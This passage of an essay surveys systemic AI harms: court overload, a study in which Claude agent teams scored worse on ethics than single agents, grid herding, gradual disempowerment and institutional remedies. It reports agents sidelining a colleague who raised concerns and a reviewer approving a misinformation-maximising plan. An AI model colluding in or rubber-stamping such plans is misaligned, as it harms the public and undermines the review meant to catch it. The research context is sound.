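More lawsuits are not necessarily harmful. Some of these people presumably had good claims and couldn't afford a lawyer, and Shah and Levy found little change in the quality of self-represented cases, judging by how they ended. So far there is evidence that courts have more work, but not that they have become less fair.

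The response to overload could do more damage than the overload. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts can't give an unlimited audience to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect some agencies to introduce more complicated forms or paid fast lanes. Those would hurt people with little money or time, who had the most to gain from cheap drafting help.

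### When agents work in teams

Systems that are each acceptable can also produce a bad result when they interact. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested single agents and teams of agents built from the same model on the same 12 tasks.

Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, and each was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. In one, a regional bank wanted more customers and higher profits, a goal that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two involved writing software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a dataset in which misinformation tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much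 as discharging one.

The agents in each consultancy team had different roles, such as research director or web search intern, and emailed one another. To make the comparison fairer, the single agent received a list of roles and had to simulate a discussion between them. A language model then scored each proposal for business value and, separately, for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's constitution.

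With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, their ethics scores were 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

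The transcripts suggest two explanations. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked on their part without considering ethics, whereas a single agent handled the whole problem. Second, when one agent raised a concern, others ignored it and then dropped that agent from their emails. Review didn't help much either. In one run, an agent devised a way to maximise misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the plan anyway.

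Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

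In the first two rows, the ethical gap almost disappeared, and the teams lost most of their business advantage. In the news task, both teams and single agents recommended less misinformation than before, but the gap between them stayed the same. GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both as a single agent and in a team, and GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the team instructions. All of these models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that a team can behave worse than its members than of how often current teams do.

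The study also doesn't show that fully aligned agents formed a misaligned team, a limitation Großmann notes in all the group studies he cites. Single agents that agreed to write a proposal for increasing painkiller sales averaged only 5.16 out of 7 for ethics, so teamwork may have worsened faults the agents already had.

The same caution applies to work by De Marzo and colleagues (2026), which Großmann describes. They count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position, and show that pressure to conform can push a population of agents towards the opposite position. This is weaker evidence of harm, because an agent that changes its position after hearing from others hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

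Shen and colleagues measured proposals and programs that nobody put into practice. A team's final proposal is an output, so a company that sells such a team can hold it to an output-level target if it tests the whole team as well as the model inside it.

Testing is harder when the agents belong to different owners. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) stresses that good behaviour by each component does not guarantee good effects on the whole system. One of its scenarios involves herding by trading agents in an electricity grid. As a simpler, invented example, suppose 100,000 homes each have an assistant that charges the car in the cheapest hour of the night. If each charger draws 7 kilowatts, demand rises by 700 megawatts in that hour, roughly the output of a large power station unit. Each assistant does what its owner asked, but together the assistants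 may overload the grid.

### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues warn of a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI takes over more of what people contribute, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever disobeys anyone.

A general strike can bring a country to a halt today. If AI did 80 per cent of the work and could carry on without people, a strike by every human worker would stop only about a fifth of the work. People could still vote, but they would have lost one way to put pressure on the government. Each step towards that point could look sensible. For example, a firm that replaces its bookkeepers with a reliable AI system gets cheaper accounts, and the system does exactly what the firm wants.

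Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) describes a hypothetical "production web" in which competing technology companies sell management assistants that recommend more profitable decisions. Eventually whole companies run and trade with one another without human involvement. Economic activity no longer has to serve human needs, and no one in particular is responsible for the result.

These forecasts depend on AI replacing people, not just helping them. Owners, voters and courts could also intervene. For example, a legislature could tax automated companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would find such policies harder to win as their bargaining power shrank. Testing models can't show how far voters can protect their interests without economic leverage. That is mostly a question for history and political science.

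### Is this a problem for alignment or for institutions?

Some people accept that these harms are possible but don't want to call them failures of alignment. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word "safety" has spread both to milder harms and to new kinds of harm. "Alignment" could spread in the same way. If a backlog in the courts counts as misalignment, engineers are given a problem they can't fix, and legislators have an excuse to wait for them to fix it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues draw a similar distinction themselves, calling a single toxic output an alignment problem but not a million acceptable letters that paralyse an agency.

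In the longer draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that overload would persist no matter how well developers aligned their models, but that current alignment methods help cause some other problems. For example, training on raters' approval tends to make a model's answers more alike, so people who consult the same few models may start to see issues the same way.

Condorcet's jury theorem shows how relying on one model can make a group less accurate without making any member less accurate. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy the answer of one model that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Real voters were never fully independent, so the actual loss would be smaller.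 The problem comes partly from how developers train models, and they could act to reduce it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will do more to determine the pace of its effects. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

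Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest such reforms for courts and agencies. A court would decide in advance which safeguards each use of AI requires. If it went from using AI for internal research memos to using it for bail recommendations, it would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, have a human approve each decision and allow appeals. They also suggest that an agency that receives too many comments could instead ask people to vote on one another's statements, or consult a panel of citizens chosen by lot. Both are harder to flood than an open comment box, though the agency still needs to make sure that participants are real people.

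Großmann agrees that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but replies that institutions also adapt to AI, sometimes in ways that create new risks. Kasneci and Kasneci worry that organisations will keep human reviewers who no longer have the time, evidence or authority to catch mistakes. If this became common, it would weaken the defence an institutional approach relies on.

People and organisations also change at different speeds. A litigant can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while Congress may take years to create a judgeship. Courts could therefore fall behind even if human behaviour determines how quickly AI is adopted, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

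### What could one model do about it?

Other researchers want models to take effects on society into account. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an early version of a framework that projects how a model's advice might spread through society over time, so that developers can use the projections in alignment. This is difficult because one answer usually has no measurable effect on society, though effects too small to measure can still matter.

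Suppose an office can handle 100 requests a month and receives $\lambda$ requests a month at random times. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to answer, in months, is

$$T = \frac{1}{100 - \lambda}$$

At 80 requests a month, people wait 1.5 days on average. One more request a month raises this to 1.58 days, so the other 80 people wait about six more days in total. At 95 requests a month, the average wait is six days, and one more request raises it to 7.5. The other 95 people wait more than 140 extra days in total, though none of them could trace the delay to a particular request or to the model that wrote it.

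An expected-outcome target could in principle include those 140 days. In practice, the model has no information about how busy the office is, and its user has as much right to an answer as anyone else in the queue. A model that turned people away to keep the queue short would be rationing access to government without authority.

Refusing requests would also achieve little if only one developer did it. Suppose its model answers 30 per cent of all requests and starts refusing half of them. If four in five of the people it refuses go to a competitor that answers them, the total number of requests answered falls by only 3 per cent.

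Developers can do more with rules that don't require a model to choose between people. A model can refuse to write a thousand comments under different names, because the problem is visible in the request. It can tell a litigant that a claim looks weak, keep documents short and check that the cases it cites exist. An agent that splits up a task can include the ethical limits with each part, and if the agents it works with ignore its concerns, it can alert a person. Home assistants could start charging cars at random times. If each car needs an hour, spreading the starts evenly over seven hours would cut the peak from 700 megawatts to 100.

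All of these are output-level rules that a developer would choose for their expected effects across many users. Testers can find some faults only by looking at many outputs together. For example, they would have to compare many answers to similar questions about a disputed policy to see that a model always frames the issue in the same way.

No developer can settle how many requests an office should accept or who should have priority. The office can limit each verified person to one submission, and a legislature can pay for more staff. A regulator can impose the same restrictions on every developer, so that careful developers don't lose their users to less careful ones. If voters want humans to keep making certain decisions, or want a share of the profits from automation, they need laws. All of these choices favour some people over others, which is a good reason to leave them to bodies the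 public can hold to account.

Unlike those bodies, developers can see a surge of similar requests before it reaches the office. Großmann suggests that when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public submission system, developers and the institution should work together directly. A duty to give early warning would make this more likely. The duty would apply to the company, since a model can't detect the surge from a single conversation.
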